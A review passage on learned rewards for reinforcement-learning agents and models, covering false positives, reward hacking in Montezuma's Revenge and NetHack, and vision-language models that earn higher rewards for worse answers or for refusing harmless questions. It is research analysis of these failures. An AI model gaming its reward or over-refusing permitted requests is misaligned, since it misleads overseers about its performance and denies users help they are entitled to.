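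In each pretraining episode, a simulated robot arm faces a table with randomly chosen objects, often with backgrounds taken from the same collection of videos. The agent gets an instruction such as "Pick up the mug", drawn from a large set that ChatGPT helped write. The reward at each step is

r = α · r_novelty + (1 − α) · r_language

where r_language is R3M's score. The novelty reward comes from Plan2Explore, a method that rewards the agent for situations where its predictions of what will happen next disagree. Adeniji and colleagues found that α = 0.9 worked well, which puts most of the weight on novelty.

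The language reward's share of the total depends on the size of each reward as well as its weight, and the novelty reward shrinks as novelty wears off. If both rewards start at 1, the language reward makes up 10% of the total. If the novelty reward later falls to 0.1 while the language reward stays at 1, the language reward makes up 0.1 / (0.09 + 0.1), or about 53%. Errors in the language reward would therefore matter more toward the end of pretraining, unless something rescales the two rewards. These numbers are illustrative, and the researchers did not measure this effect.

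After pretraining, LAMP discards R3M's reward. The agent gets one fixed instruction that roughly fits the new task and trains on a reward computed from the simulator's true state. This reward also gives credit for partial progress, so the agent doesn't have to find the goal by luck. For stability, the researchers limited how much the critic, which estimates future reward, could change. Bad critic estimates also seemed to be the problem when Du and colleagues fine-tuned their agents in Crafter.

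Adeniji and colleagues tested LAMP with three seeds on RLBench, a standard collection of robot tasks. On every task in their main results, LAMP learned faster than an agent trained from scratch. It also matched or beat an agent pretrained with Plan2Explore alone. This second comparison matters more because it shows what the noisy language reward added to an ordinary novelty reward. The language reward seems to have helped on some tasks and made little difference on others.

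The researchers favor the explanation that the language reward draws the arm toward meaningful interactions with objects. They also suggest that training on many different rewards gives the network representations that adapt quickly to a new reward. If that is the main reason pretraining helps, the rewards might help even when they are often wrong, as long as they are varied. Comparing LAMP with Plan2Explore can't separate the two explanations or show how much better an accurate language reward would have done.

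### DLLM: keeping the task reward throughout

DLLM has no separate pretraining phase. Liu and colleagues test whether a caption-based bonus can help an agent that also receives the game's own reward throughout training.

In Crafter, they report both the total reward and the game's official score. The score combines the success rates on all N achievements:

score = exp((1/N) Σₖ ln(1 + sₖ)) − 1

where sₖ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement k. The logarithm gives rare achievements more weight. Raising a success rate from 0% to 1% increases ln(1 + s) by 0.69, but raising it from 90% to 91% increases it by only 0.01.

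The table compares DLLM with three strong methods. DreamerV3 is a successor to DreamerV2. Dynalang is a similar agent whose world model also predicts text, and Achievement Distillation was designed to discover achievements that build on one another. The Crafter results are after one million steps and the Minecraft results after 100 million.

| Method | Crafter score | Crafter reward | Minecraft reward |
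|---|---|---|---|
| DLLM with GPT-4 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Achievement Distillation | 21.8 | 12.6 | Not tested |
| Dynalang | 16.4 | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| DreamerV3 | 14.5 | 11.7 | 9.1 |

DLLM had the highest score in Crafter but not the highest reward. The most useful comparison is with Dynalang, which builds its world model in the same way. DLLM's score was 10 points higher than Dynalang's, but its reward was only 0.9 higher, less than the standard deviation of either result. The bonus seems to have helped mostly with rarer achievements, such as making stone tools and collecting iron. After five million steps, DLLM's score was 38.1, compared with 50.5 for human experts.

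In Minecraft, the agent gets +1 for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond. DLLM averaged 10.0, about one milestone more than DreamerV3.

Liu and colleagues also varied the quality of the goals in HomeGrid. DLLM did better than Dynalang even when the language model had only the task description. It improved when the language model also learned where the relevant objects were. With information about everything in the house, it improved again and did about as well as an agent that always received correct instructions. Swapping GPT-3.5 for GPT-4 raised the Crafter score from 24.4 to 26.4. All of these changes affect which goals the agent pursues, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the captioner wrongly reports that the agent has reached a goal.

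In the same experiments, ELLM failed in HomeGrid and earned an average reward of 0.3 in Minecraft, far below the 4.1 that plain PPO earned. Liu and colleagues suggest that ELLM couldn't interpret the task descriptions in HomeGrid and that Minecraft was too complex for it. They don't attribute either failure to false positives, and a comparison between whole methods can't show whether the goals, the captions or the learning algorithm caused the failures.

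## How do learned rewards compare with true rewards, and with none, on long tasks?

Huang and colleagues trained agents on long tasks in three games with learned rewards, with an exploration bonus, and with neither. In two of the games, agents with learned rewards scored lower than agents with no language reward, and in the third, no agent got far enough to allow a comparison. In a separate experiment with simulated, controlled reward errors, false positives hurt performance a lot even though the agent also received every correct reward. But those agents explored well enough to reach the goal without any language reward, so the experiment understates how harmful missing rewards can be.

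### Three long tasks

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through rooms with ladders, ropes, enemies and locked doors. To leave the first room, the agent has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and then to a platform, climb down a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull, climb a third ladder, grab a key, and carry it back to a door near the start. The game rewards few of these steps. Huang and colleagues wrote 97 instructions that lead the agent through the game, such as "climb down the middle ladder".

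Minigrid's "Go To Seq" task takes place in a three-by-three grid of small rooms. The agent must find at least three objects and touch them in the right order, and it gets a reward of 1 only after completing the whole sequence. The researchers randomly generated 50 of these tasks for training. The instructions state the task, so an agent that follows them is doing what the game rewards.

The third game was Crafter without the rule changes that Du and colleagues had made. Its instructions were a fixed list of steps toward mining a diamond.

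All the agents in this comparison received the game's own reward, so "no language reward" means that the agent had only that reward, sometimes with an exploration bonus. ELLM had no task reward during pretraining, but it had two safeguards that ELLM- lacks. It scored only successful actions and rewarded each goal only once per episode.

Each agent trained for about one million frames, the usual limit in Crafter. The researchers scored agents in all three games with Crafter's official metric, using the games' internal records to check which subtasks each agent had completed. The score ranges from 0 to 100 and depends on success rates on all subtasks, so an agent can't get a high score from one lucky episode.

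### Learned rewards against an exploration bonus

Every agent in the table learned with PPO. DEIR is an exploration bonus, and the last two agents received both a learned reward and this bonus.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.99 | 16.86 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.56 | 19.76 |
| PixL2R | 0.142 | 12.42 | 9.41 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.41 | 10.83 |
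| PixL2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.37 | 10.44 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.99 | 11.86 |

The Montezuma's Revenge column shows very little. If the 97 instructions are the subtasks, an agent that always completed the same three and no others would score 0.153. Completing a fourth in about 5% of episodes would raise its score to DEIR's 0.174. All six agents were stuck near the start of the game, and one million frames was probably far too few for any of these methods to get further.

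The best evidence that learned rewards can do harm comes from Minigrid. Adding the ELLM- reward to DEIR lowered the score by 44%, and adding the PixL2R reward lowered it by 69%. Missing rewards can hardly explain these drops, because if the reward model had never detected anything, the agent would have been left with DEIR alone and should have scored about 56. The instructions can't explain them either, since they describe exactly what the agent has to do.

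The size of the learned rewards may have made their errors more harmful. The game gives a reward of 1 for the whole sequence, while the learned reward can reach 2.0 for each instruction, or 6 for a sequence of three, before any scaling. The discount factor in Minigrid was only 0.95, so a true reward of 1 that is 50 steps away is worth about 0.08. A single false reward of 0.3 on the current step is worth almost four times as much. With smaller language rewards or a higher discount factor, the same errors might have done less damage.

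Without the bonus, the evidence from Minigrid is weaker. ELLM- scored 5.6 lower than plain PPO, but its standard deviation was 10. PixL2R scored about half as much as plain PPO, with a standard deviation of only 2.4.

In Crafter, both learned rewards did much worse than no language reward, and adding DEIR helped only a little. But the fixed list of instructions, which ignored dangers such as zombies, probably accounts for part of the gap. Even perfect rewards for following this list might have lowered the score, and the researchers don't report testing them in Crafter. The results therefore show that this way of using instructions failed, but not how much false positives contributed.

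### Simulating the errors

A learned reward model makes many kinds of error. *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) isolates false positives by replacing the learned model with simulated ones that read the agent's true state from the game. The later paper reuses these results. The agents had to get through one of three rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, with 20 million frames per run, 20 times as many as in the comparison above. The game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chose, to make memorizing a sequence of moves harder.

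The perfect reward model rewarded the agent for reaching each instruction's target, but only in the right order. A second model also gave a smaller reward for partial matches, which the later paper describes as coming within a certain distance of the target. A third model also ignored the order, so the agent could earn the reward for the last instruction without following the others.

Completing the whole route still earned the most reward under all three models, so in theory the false rewards did not change the best policy and could only misdirect the agent's search.

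The 2023 experiments also included a real learned reward, a classifier that predicted whether the agent's recent behavior matched an instruction. It was trained on 5,000 three-second clips of people playing the game, with descriptions from crowd workers.

The next table gives the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. These runs used RND as the exploration bonus instead of DEIR. The learning-speed figure is based on how many times the agent had won by each point in training, so it is higher for agents that learned early.

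| Language reward | Success without RND | Success with RND | Learning speed with RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0.550 |
| Perfect | 100% (first room only) | 100% | 0.608 |
| Small false rewards near targets | Not reported | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| False rewards, order ignored | Not reported | 16.7% | 0.051 |
| Learned classifier | Not reported | 16.7% | 0.069 |

With RND, agents always succeeded if they had no language reward or a perfect one. Small false rewards cut learning speed to a third of the speed without a language reward, and more than a quarter of the runs failed. When the reward model also ignored the order of the instructions, five out of six runs failed. The learned classifier did about as badly, with 16.7% success compared with 100% for the perfect reward. This is the most direct comparison of learned and true language rewards on these tasks.

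The later paper gives these results as averages over five runs, but that can't be right for the success rates. Five runs can only produce multiples of 20%, and five runs in each of three rooms couldn't produce 16.7%. The 2023 paper lists ten random seeds, and its success rates for individual rooms are all multiples of 10%. The percentages therefore fit ten runs per room, or 30 in total. On that count, 22 runs succeeded with small false rewards and five succeeded when the order didn't matter.

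### The three rooms tell different stories

The averages hide large differences between the rooms. Each cell gives the learning speed and the share of runs that succeeded, all with RND.

| Room | No language reward | Perfect | Small false rewards | Order ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First room, with the key | 0.633, 100% | 0.571, 100% | 0.165, 70% | 0% |
| Room with laser gates | 0.201, 100% | 0.433, 100% | 0.225, 50% | 0.152, 50% |
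| Room with ropes and a torch | 0.817, 100% | 0.821, 100% | 0.161, 100% | 0% |

In the room with the torch, small false rewards slowed learning to about a fifth of its normal speed, but all ten agents eventually succeeded. In the first room, three out of ten did not succeed during training. More training might have helped some of them, since completing the route was still the best policy.

The room with the laser gates is the easiest of the three, according to Huang and colleagues. Small false rewards didn't slow learning there on average, yet half of the runs failed. If the failed runs counted as zero, the successful ones must have had an average learning speed of about 0.45, which is more than twice the speed without a language reward and about the same as with a perfect one. The noisy reward apparently either led the agent quickly to the goal or trapped it somewhere else, which the average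 speed alone would not have shown.

When the reward model ignored the order, every run failed in the other two rooms. In the first room, maps of the agents' movements showed that the agents pursued the reward for walking to the door, which doesn't open without the key.

Even the perfect reward lowered the learning speed in the first room, from 0.633 to 0.571. The agents with only RND had found a shortcut by jumping straight to the rope, while the instructions led the others down the ladder first. Correct rewards can therefore slow an agent down if the instructions describe a poor route, but the effect was small compared with that of the false rewards. In the later paper, Huang and colleagues describe the perfect reward and the exploration bonus as working remarkably well together, though nearly all of the improvement from combining them came from the room with the laser gates.

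Ten runs per room are also too few to measure the failure rates accurately. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 35% and 93%. The broad pattern is more reliable than any single number because the drop in learning speed was large in two of the three rooms.

### Which error hurts more?

Huang and colleagues conclude from these experiments that false positives do more harm than false negatives. They treat the agent with RND and no language reward as the extreme case of false negatives, in which the reward model misses every success. This agent always succeeded, while agents that received false positive rewards often failed, even though they also received all the correct rewards.

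The comparison is fair for an agent that can reach the goal by exploring on its own, since it loses little when the language reward is missing. Without RND, the agent explored less well. It always succeeded in the first room when given a perfect language reward, but failed in every room when given no language reward.

The researchers report no runs that combine false positives with plain PPO. They argue that false positives would do even more damage without RND, but an agent that always fails without a language reward can't have a lower success rate with a noisy one. A reward model with many false positives might still help this agent. The missing runs would have been the best test of whether false positives are worse than no language reward in general or only for agents that already explore well.

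No real reward model misses every reward, so the effect of missing only some matters more in practice. The 2023 experiments also tested instructions that skipped intermediate steps, such as going straight from the conveyor belt to the rope, and found no statistically significant effect on learning speed. Leaving out a whole kind of information, such as what the agent should do at each place, made learning slower and less predictable. Skipping steps in the instructions has much the same effect as using a reward model that misses those steps, so the first result supports the view that a few scattered false negatives do little harm, at least when the agent also has an exploration bonus.

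The later paper compares the two errors more directly, using simulated versions of PixL2R. One version removes the reward from x% of the states that should earn it. The other keeps all the correct rewards and adds a one-time reward of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. The false positives lowered the final score more than the missing rewards did.

But the same percentage can produce different amounts of error. Suppose there are 97 targets with a reward of 1 each, the map has 5,000 other locations, and x is 10. The first version then removes about 10 rewards, with a total value of about 10. The second adds 500 false rewards, with a total value of 50. An agent that never gets past the third instruction can lose at most three correct rewards, but it may find dozens of false ones nearby.

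These numbers are invented, but any large map with few targets has the same imbalance. The imbalance is partly realistic, since a reward model has far more opportunities for false positives than for false negatives on a long task. The test therefore shows that a given *rate* of false positives can be worse than the same rate of false negatives, but not that one false positive is worse than one false negative. Showing that would require removing and adding rewards of equal total value in the part of the map that the agent visits.

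### Evidence from elsewhere

All these comparisons come from one group. The 2023 paper doesn't independently confirm the later one, which Huang and colleagues presented at a 2025 workshop on planning and reinforcement learning, because both contain the same simulated results. Bahdanau and colleagues' agents, by contrast, learned well despite many early false positives, but their tasks were much shorter and their reward model kept training alongside the agent.

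Even random rewards seem to help some language models. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable answer-checking programs, the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and most of the gains disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition. Researchers disagree about the cause. Training may have strengthened a habit the model already had, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, or led it to recall memorized answers, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that random rewards can help only if the starting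 model can already produce useful behavior. An untrained agent in Montezuma's Revenge has no such behavior to strengthen, so the result doesn't apply to it. False rewards in the game also differ from random ones because they favor particular behavior, such as going to a locked door.

The benefit also largely disappeared when the mathematics problems were new to the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on calculation problems that could not have appeared in its earlier training data. Accuracy rose steadily with correct rewards, but only slightly and unpredictably, if at all, with random ones. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones made performance collapse quickly.

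According to *Checking the Checkers*, how much unreliable rewards harm language models depends on several conditions, including the structure of the errors, what the model can already do, the length of training and the supply of correct rewards. The last two can determine whether errors only delay learning or prevent it. Huang and colleagues saw both outcomes in agents trained with the same small false rewards for 20 million frames. In the room with the torch, every agent learned late, while in the first room some never learned.

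## Do agents learn to seek out the errors?

An agent can receive thousands of false rewards without seeking them out. If a reward model gives false rewards equally often in every situation, they add noise that hurts training, but the agent can't do anything to get more of them. If false rewards are more common in some situations, training can teach the agent to bring those situations about, which is called reward hacking.

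Training records can help distinguish noise from reward hacking. If the false positives are only noise, their rate stays about the same, and true success usually rises when the learned reward does. If the agent is hacking the reward, false positives become more frequent, and the learned reward keeps rising while true success stalls or falls. For example, an agent might go from 20 false rewards per episode to 200 without ever reaching the goal.

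Each of these signs can also have a harmless cause. The learned reward can rise before the success rate does because the agent is earning correct rewards for the early steps of a long task. False rewards per episode can double because the agent survives twice as long, so counting them per step is more informative. Even the rate per step can rise if a more capable agent reaches rooms where the reward model happens to make more mistakes. Researchers can test for this by training a control agent without the learned reward and running the reward model on recordings of its behavior. If the control agent triggers false positives just as often, the learned reward probably didn't teach the other agent to seek them.

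### Cliffs and a locked door

Huang and colleagues mapped where agents in Montezuma's Revenge received rewards from a learned reward model. The rewards covered large areas instead of clustering around the places named in the instructions, and agents received them for falling off cliffs. The researchers call this reward hacking. They also describe agents that settled for the easiest rewarded movements, such as walking in one direction, instead of making the well-timed jumps the game requires.

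The map is good evidence that the reward model produced false positives, but weaker evidence that the agents sought them out. Beginners often fall off ledges in this game, so a map of rewards would show some below the ledges even if the agent were learning to avoid falls. Reward hacking would make falls more common as training went on, or more common than in an agent without the learned reward. Huang and colleagues do not report either comparison for the learned model.

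The agents that fixated on the last instruction, walking left to the locked door, provide better evidence. Their simulated reward model ignored the order of the instructions. Agents with the same exploration bonus but no language reward always got through that room, so the false reward must have caused the fixation, which means the fixated agents learned to produce an error.

But the agents would have earned more reward by completing the whole route. Huang and colleagues describe them as stuck in a local optimum (they write "local minima"), a policy that earns more than similar policies but less than a very different one would. They add that when every episode starts in the same place, as it does here, the learning algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. Better exploration could help such an agent find a better policy. But if the false reward had been worth more than completing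 the route, better exploration would only have led the agent to the false reward sooner.

The maps therefore don't show the most serious kind of exploitation, in which cheating earns more reward than doing the task. The agent's behavior at the door is misdirected search, and its behavior at the cliffs could be either misdirected search or clumsy play.

### Finding the oracle without leaving the first level

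A clearer example of an agent fooling a detector comes from NetHack, a dungeon game that draws its world in text symbols. On 10 to 20% of screens it also shows a short message, such as "The door opens." Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used these messages as ready-made captions. They showed pairs of them to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and asked which it preferred, with "neither" as a possible answer. They then trained a small network to give each message a score r that fits these preferences:

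P(message 1 preferred to message 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

For example, if two messages score 2 and 1, the network predicts a 73% chance that the language model will choose the higher-scoring one. If a message's score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives that score as a reward, which shrinks each time the message recurs in an episode.

An agent trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the game score itself. The problem appeared in a harder task, which gives a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. An agent that received both the learned reward and the task reward succeeded about 30% of the time.

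Klissarov and colleagues examined how the agent succeeded and found that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. While the agent hallucinates, the game shows monsters as characters from other parts of the dungeon. The agent then stopped attacking and stayed near a monster until the monster looked like the oracle, and the environment marked the task complete.

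The false positive came from the environment's check, which researchers would normally treat as ground truth, not from the learned reward. The check tested whether the oracle's symbol was on the screen, but the screen shows what the character perceives, which may differ from what is there.

Agents trained on the task reward alone never discovered the trick. Learned rewards for messages about events such as killing monsters taught the agent to fight and to survive long enough to encounter a yellow mold. The reward model also received only the message, not the map or the dungeon level. A message about a successful fight therefore earned the same reward on the first level as it would have on the sixth, and the agent could collect such rewards without getting closer to the real oracle.

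Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, where rewards that each lead to reasonable behavior on their own lead to behavior nobody intended when added together. The result also depended on small details of the language model's prompt. When the researchers reworded it without changing its meaning much, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. Agents still did well when the researchers counted success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating, although they succeeded less often.

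The success rate alone would not have revealed the problem, because it came from the same faulty check as the reward. The researchers found the problem by looking at what the agent did, and a record of the deepest level reached would also have revealed it. Any test for hacking needs a measure of success that the agent can't exploit in the same way as the reward.

### Higher rewards for worse answers

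In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked reward and quality separately in models that answer questions about images. In their main task, the model should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Each episode is a single answer, with no environment to explore. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the answers after training, and its judgments served as a proxy for their true quality.

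The training rewards in this task came from simple rules instead of a learned model. The simplest rule, called outcome-only, detects refusals by searching the answer for phrases such as "I cannot". If the question is risky, a refusal scores +3 and any other answer scores −3. If the question is harmless, a refusal scores −1.5 and any other answer scores +1.5. The rule also subtracts 0.01 per word and adds 0.1 to answers longer than five words.

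This rule can be hacked in two ways. First, a helpful 100-word answer to a harmless question scores 1.5 − 1 + 0.1 = 0.6, while six irrelevant words score 1.54, because the rule doesn't measure the answer's quality. Second, the model isn't given the label that marks a question as risky. If its estimated probability of risk is p, refusing scores 3p − 1.5(1 − p) on average, and answering scores the negative of that. Refusing therefore scores higher whenever p is above one third, so the policy that maximizes reward refuses many questions that are probably harmless.

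With this reward, the smallest model showed the pattern expected of hacking. Its reward rose during training while the judge's scores fell, ending 0.98 points lower on a 10-point scale than before reinforcement learning. The judge classified 42.6% of the model's answers as hacking.

Yao and colleagues then made the reward more informative. One version rewards using the same words as a reference answer. Another also rewards naming things in the picture and penalizes words that neither the picture nor the reference supports. The table shows the share of answers classified as hacking when all questions were clearly harmless or clearly risky.

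| Size of the trained model | Outcome only | With reference answer | With picture keywords too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Comparing answers with a reference reduced hacking at every model size. Adding the picture keywords increased it again, probably because a model can be rewarded for listing objects without using them to answer the question. Larger models hacked less, but with the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the largest model's answers were still worse than before reinforcement learning.

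In a separate task about charts, Yao and colleagues had a VLM check whether answers matched the picture, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the checker is reliable. But the keyword and VLM checkers worked on different tasks, which could explain part of the difference. The VLM that supplied the reward was also the final judge, so the evaluation could have missed it if the trained model had learned to fool that VLM.

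A model may also have given bad answers before reinforcement learning, so a high hacking rate doesn't show that training caused the problem. The researchers therefore measured the newly rewarded failure rate, which is the share of hacking among answers that earned a higher reward than the model's earlier answer to the same question. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers involve hacking, and the reward rose on 600 questions, where 300 of the new answers involve hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate is then 50%, compared with 40% overall, so the reward rose disproportionately on bad answers.

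Yao and colleagues found this pattern in their smallest and largest models, with the outcome-only reward and with the reference answers. They take this as confirmation that training created new failures, but their measure doesn't account for whether the earlier answer was also bad. For example, if a model refused a harmless question in 30 words before training and in eight words afterward, the outcome-only reward rises by 0.22 and the refusal counts as newly rewarded, even though the model was already refusing. The fall in the judge's average score is better evidence that training made the answers worse.

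The measure is meant to separate new failures from inherited ones, not hacking from noise. The rules make the same mistake every time for the same answer, so a model can learn to rely on it. The experiments don't compare these errors with random errors of a similar size.

Another experiment tested how the learning algorithm affects hacking. The reward gave +5 for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for most other answers, whatever the question. RLOO reached high rewards fastest, and 67 to 68% of its answers were hacking. GRPO learned most slowly, and its rate was 48 to 53%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% with the smallest model to 45.5% with the 8-billion-parameter model, so the algorithms' ranking depends on the model's size.

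### Which reward designs invite exploitation

Agents have the most obvious incentive to seek out errors when rewards are repeatable, because repetition can turn a small error into a large total. Repeatable rewards also cause trouble without errors. When Du and colleagues removed ELLM's rule that each goal is rewarded only once per episode, the agent repeated a few easy goals. It was being rewarded for goals it had actually achieved, so a more accurate reward model would not have helped. The once-per-episode rule helps with both problems because the agent gains nothing from repeating a goal in the same episode.

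A cap on the total reward per instruction is less strict. The older designs that Huang and colleagues tested set this cap at 2.0. Over the 97 instructions for Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that triggered enough false matches could in theory collect about 194, before any scaling, without completing any of them.

Motif allows repeated messages but divides a message's reward by N^β, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. A message worth 1 that appears 100 times would earn 18.6 in total if β = 0.5, 5.2 if β = 1, and 1.6 if β = 2. Some limit like this is necessary because an agent can produce certain messages at will. When Klissarov and colleagues asked the language model to prefer agents that collect gold, one of the highest-scoring messages was "In what direction?", which NetHack displays when the player starts certain actions.

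Graded scores can also lead the agent toward the reward model's largest errors. Suppose the goal is "drink water" and the threshold is 0.5. Standing in a field scores 0.52, standing near a lake scores 0.61, and facing the water scores 0.70. The agent earns a slightly higher reward at each step without drinking. These rising scores are useful if they continue up to drinking, because they then work like a dense reward. But if facing the water scores higher than drinking it, the agent has a reason to stop before it drinks.

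A binary reward gives the agent no reason to raise a score that is already above the threshold. But it rewards a weak false match as much as a perfect true one, so it needs a higher threshold. All three situations would earn the full reward of 1 with a threshold of 0.5, and nothing with a threshold of 0.75.

Taking the maximum over many goals gives the agent more errors to exploit, because a false positive on any one goal is enough to earn reward. Suppose 2% of goals have an error that the agent can trigger at will. With a single goal, the chance that such an error is available is 2%. If the language model suggests 50 different goals during training, the chance that at least one has such an error is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, assuming the errors are independent.

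Using one instruction at a time leaves the agent fewer errors to exploit, and requiring it to complete the instructions in order prevents it from skipping to the easiest instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the agent then gets no reward for walking to the door until it has the key. This protection fails if the reward model wrongly judges an earlier step complete, because the next instruction becomes available too soon.

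An agent could also exploit information missing from the reward model's input. If a single camera films the robot arm, the reward model may be unable to determine depth, so a gripper anywhere on the line between the camera and an object can look as if it is touching the object. An agent could learn to stop on that line, well short of the object. A second camera at a different angle would show the gap.

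Finally, if the reward model is fixed, the agent has all of training to find the model's errors. Motif's reward model and those that Huang and colleagues tested stay fixed while the agent trains. Bahdanau and colleagues trained their model alongside the agent, so it had many chances to unlearn errors that the agent exploited often.

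## Do stronger reward models make fewer false positives?

On recorded episodes, stronger reward models usually make fewer false positives, but larger models aren't always stronger. In several comparisons, training the model on examples of failure or giving it better evidence helped more than making it larger. Few experiments have tested whether the improvement lasts once an agent trains on the model's rewards, so that is less certain.

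### The 2023 claim that size would help

In 2023, two groups using CLIP argued for larger models. Their models and results are now outdated, but both groups trained agents on the rewards, which most later studies of reward models do not do.

In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot to adopt poses. The reward at each step was the cosine similarity between the current image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", with no threshold. With the largest CLIP model publicly available at the time, the robot learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate. One of the researchers judged 100 recordings per pose and counted a recording as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

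The researchers then trained the robot to kneel with each of four CLIP models. It succeeded 100% of the time with the largest model and never with the other three, over two training runs each. They also compared each model's scores with human labels of kneeling and non-kneeling states, using a measure called EPIC distance. For goals that are either reached or not, it is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the scores and the labels. A distance of 0.6 means a correlation of 0.28, and a distance of 0.4 means 0.68. The distance shrank steadily as the models grew, while the robot's success jumped from 0% to 100%. A gradual gain in accuracy may therefore make no visible difference to an agent until it passes some point that is hard to predict.

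This correlation depends on the gap between the average scores of kneeling states and all other states. It can be high even if one wrong pose scores better than kneeling, in which case training would push the robot toward that pose.

The robot never learned to cross its arms, and it put its hands on its hips in only 64% of recordings. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP couldn't distinguish these poses from ordinary standing. But making only the colours of the robot and background more realistic raised success at kneeling from 36% to 91%, so the unrealistic colours caused some of the recognition errors. The researchers expected larger models to overcome most of these limits, but left testing whether such rewards remain reliable when an agent optimizes them to future work.

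*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli et al., 2023, Google DeepMind) used CLIP to give agents a reward of 1 or 0. The reward model compares the image with the goal and a fixed set of other goals, then converts the similarities into probabilities. If the goal's probability exceeds a threshold, the agent receives 1 and the episode ends. The agents had to find, lift and place objects in a simulated home, or open apps on a simulated phone. They never received the true reward.

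The researchers compared four CLIP models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Larger models had higher precision and recall on recorded episodes from the simulated home. Agents trained with the larger models also reached more goals according to the simulator, including goals they had not trained on. The models' image encoders also differed in design, so size may not explain the whole improvement.

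Even the best of these models was inaccurate. The plot of their results extends only to about 0.30 for precision and 0.25 for recall, so apparently most of the rewards on these recordings would have been false. The agents still improved. The learned and true rewards rose together, with a steady gap between them, and Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget. Ending the episode at the first reward probably helped, because an agent could not collect the same false positive repeatedly.

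### Grading robot videos

Lee and colleagues' benchmark tests how well current generative VLMs can grade a whole video of a robot episode. Each model receives the video and the task description, then grades the final state from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The table gives each model's mean absolute error, the average distance between its grades and human-verified grades.

| Model | Mean absolute error |
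|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 |

Within the Qwen3-VL family, going from 4 to 8 billion parameters cut the error by 0.14. But GPT-5 mini did better than GPT-5, and the best model, RoboReward 8B, had only 8 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues made RoboReward 8B by training Qwen3-VL 8B to grade robot episodes. This training cut the error by 0.23, a larger reduction than the one from doubling the untrained model's size.

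Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures by pairing a video with a task the robot had not done, or by cutting the video off before the robot finished. When they left these artificial failures out of the training data, the 4-billion-parameter model's error was 1.450 instead of 0.845, which is worse than the 1.032 it had before any of this training. The remaining data still included real failures, but from only one kind of robot. A model that sees too few failures may learn to give high grades to almost everything.

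The mean absolute error doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives, or a few large errors from many small ones. Suppose every episode is a complete failure and should get a 1. A model that gives a 5 to one episode in six and a 1 to the rest has an error of 0.67. A model that gives a 2 to two thirds of the episodes and a 1 to the rest has the same error, but it never gives a failure the full reward.

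GPT-5's error also varied between robot datasets, with 0.283 on one and 1.366 on another, so an agent could face far more errors than we would expect from the overall average.

Lee and colleagues then used the grades as rewards for a real robot arm. The table shows the arm's success rates on two tasks, each measured over 20 trials. In the version with human rewards, a person gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

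| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Policies trained with RoboReward 8B succeeded less often than those trained with human rewards, by 25 and 10 percentage points. With so few trials, these gaps amount to five and two successes, so chance could explain either. Chance is much less likely to explain the toy monkey result with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, where the robot succeeded twice in 20 trials, compared with 15 times under human rewards.

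In simulation, where the true reward was available, agents trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, but agents trained on learned success-or-failure labels did significantly worse. The researchers also trained agents with reward models of varying accuracy until performance stopped changing. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy on recordings and the agent's true performance was 0.83. Most of these reward models were checkpoints of one model, so the correlation is evidence that accuracy helps, but not that size does.

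### Judges of computer-use agents

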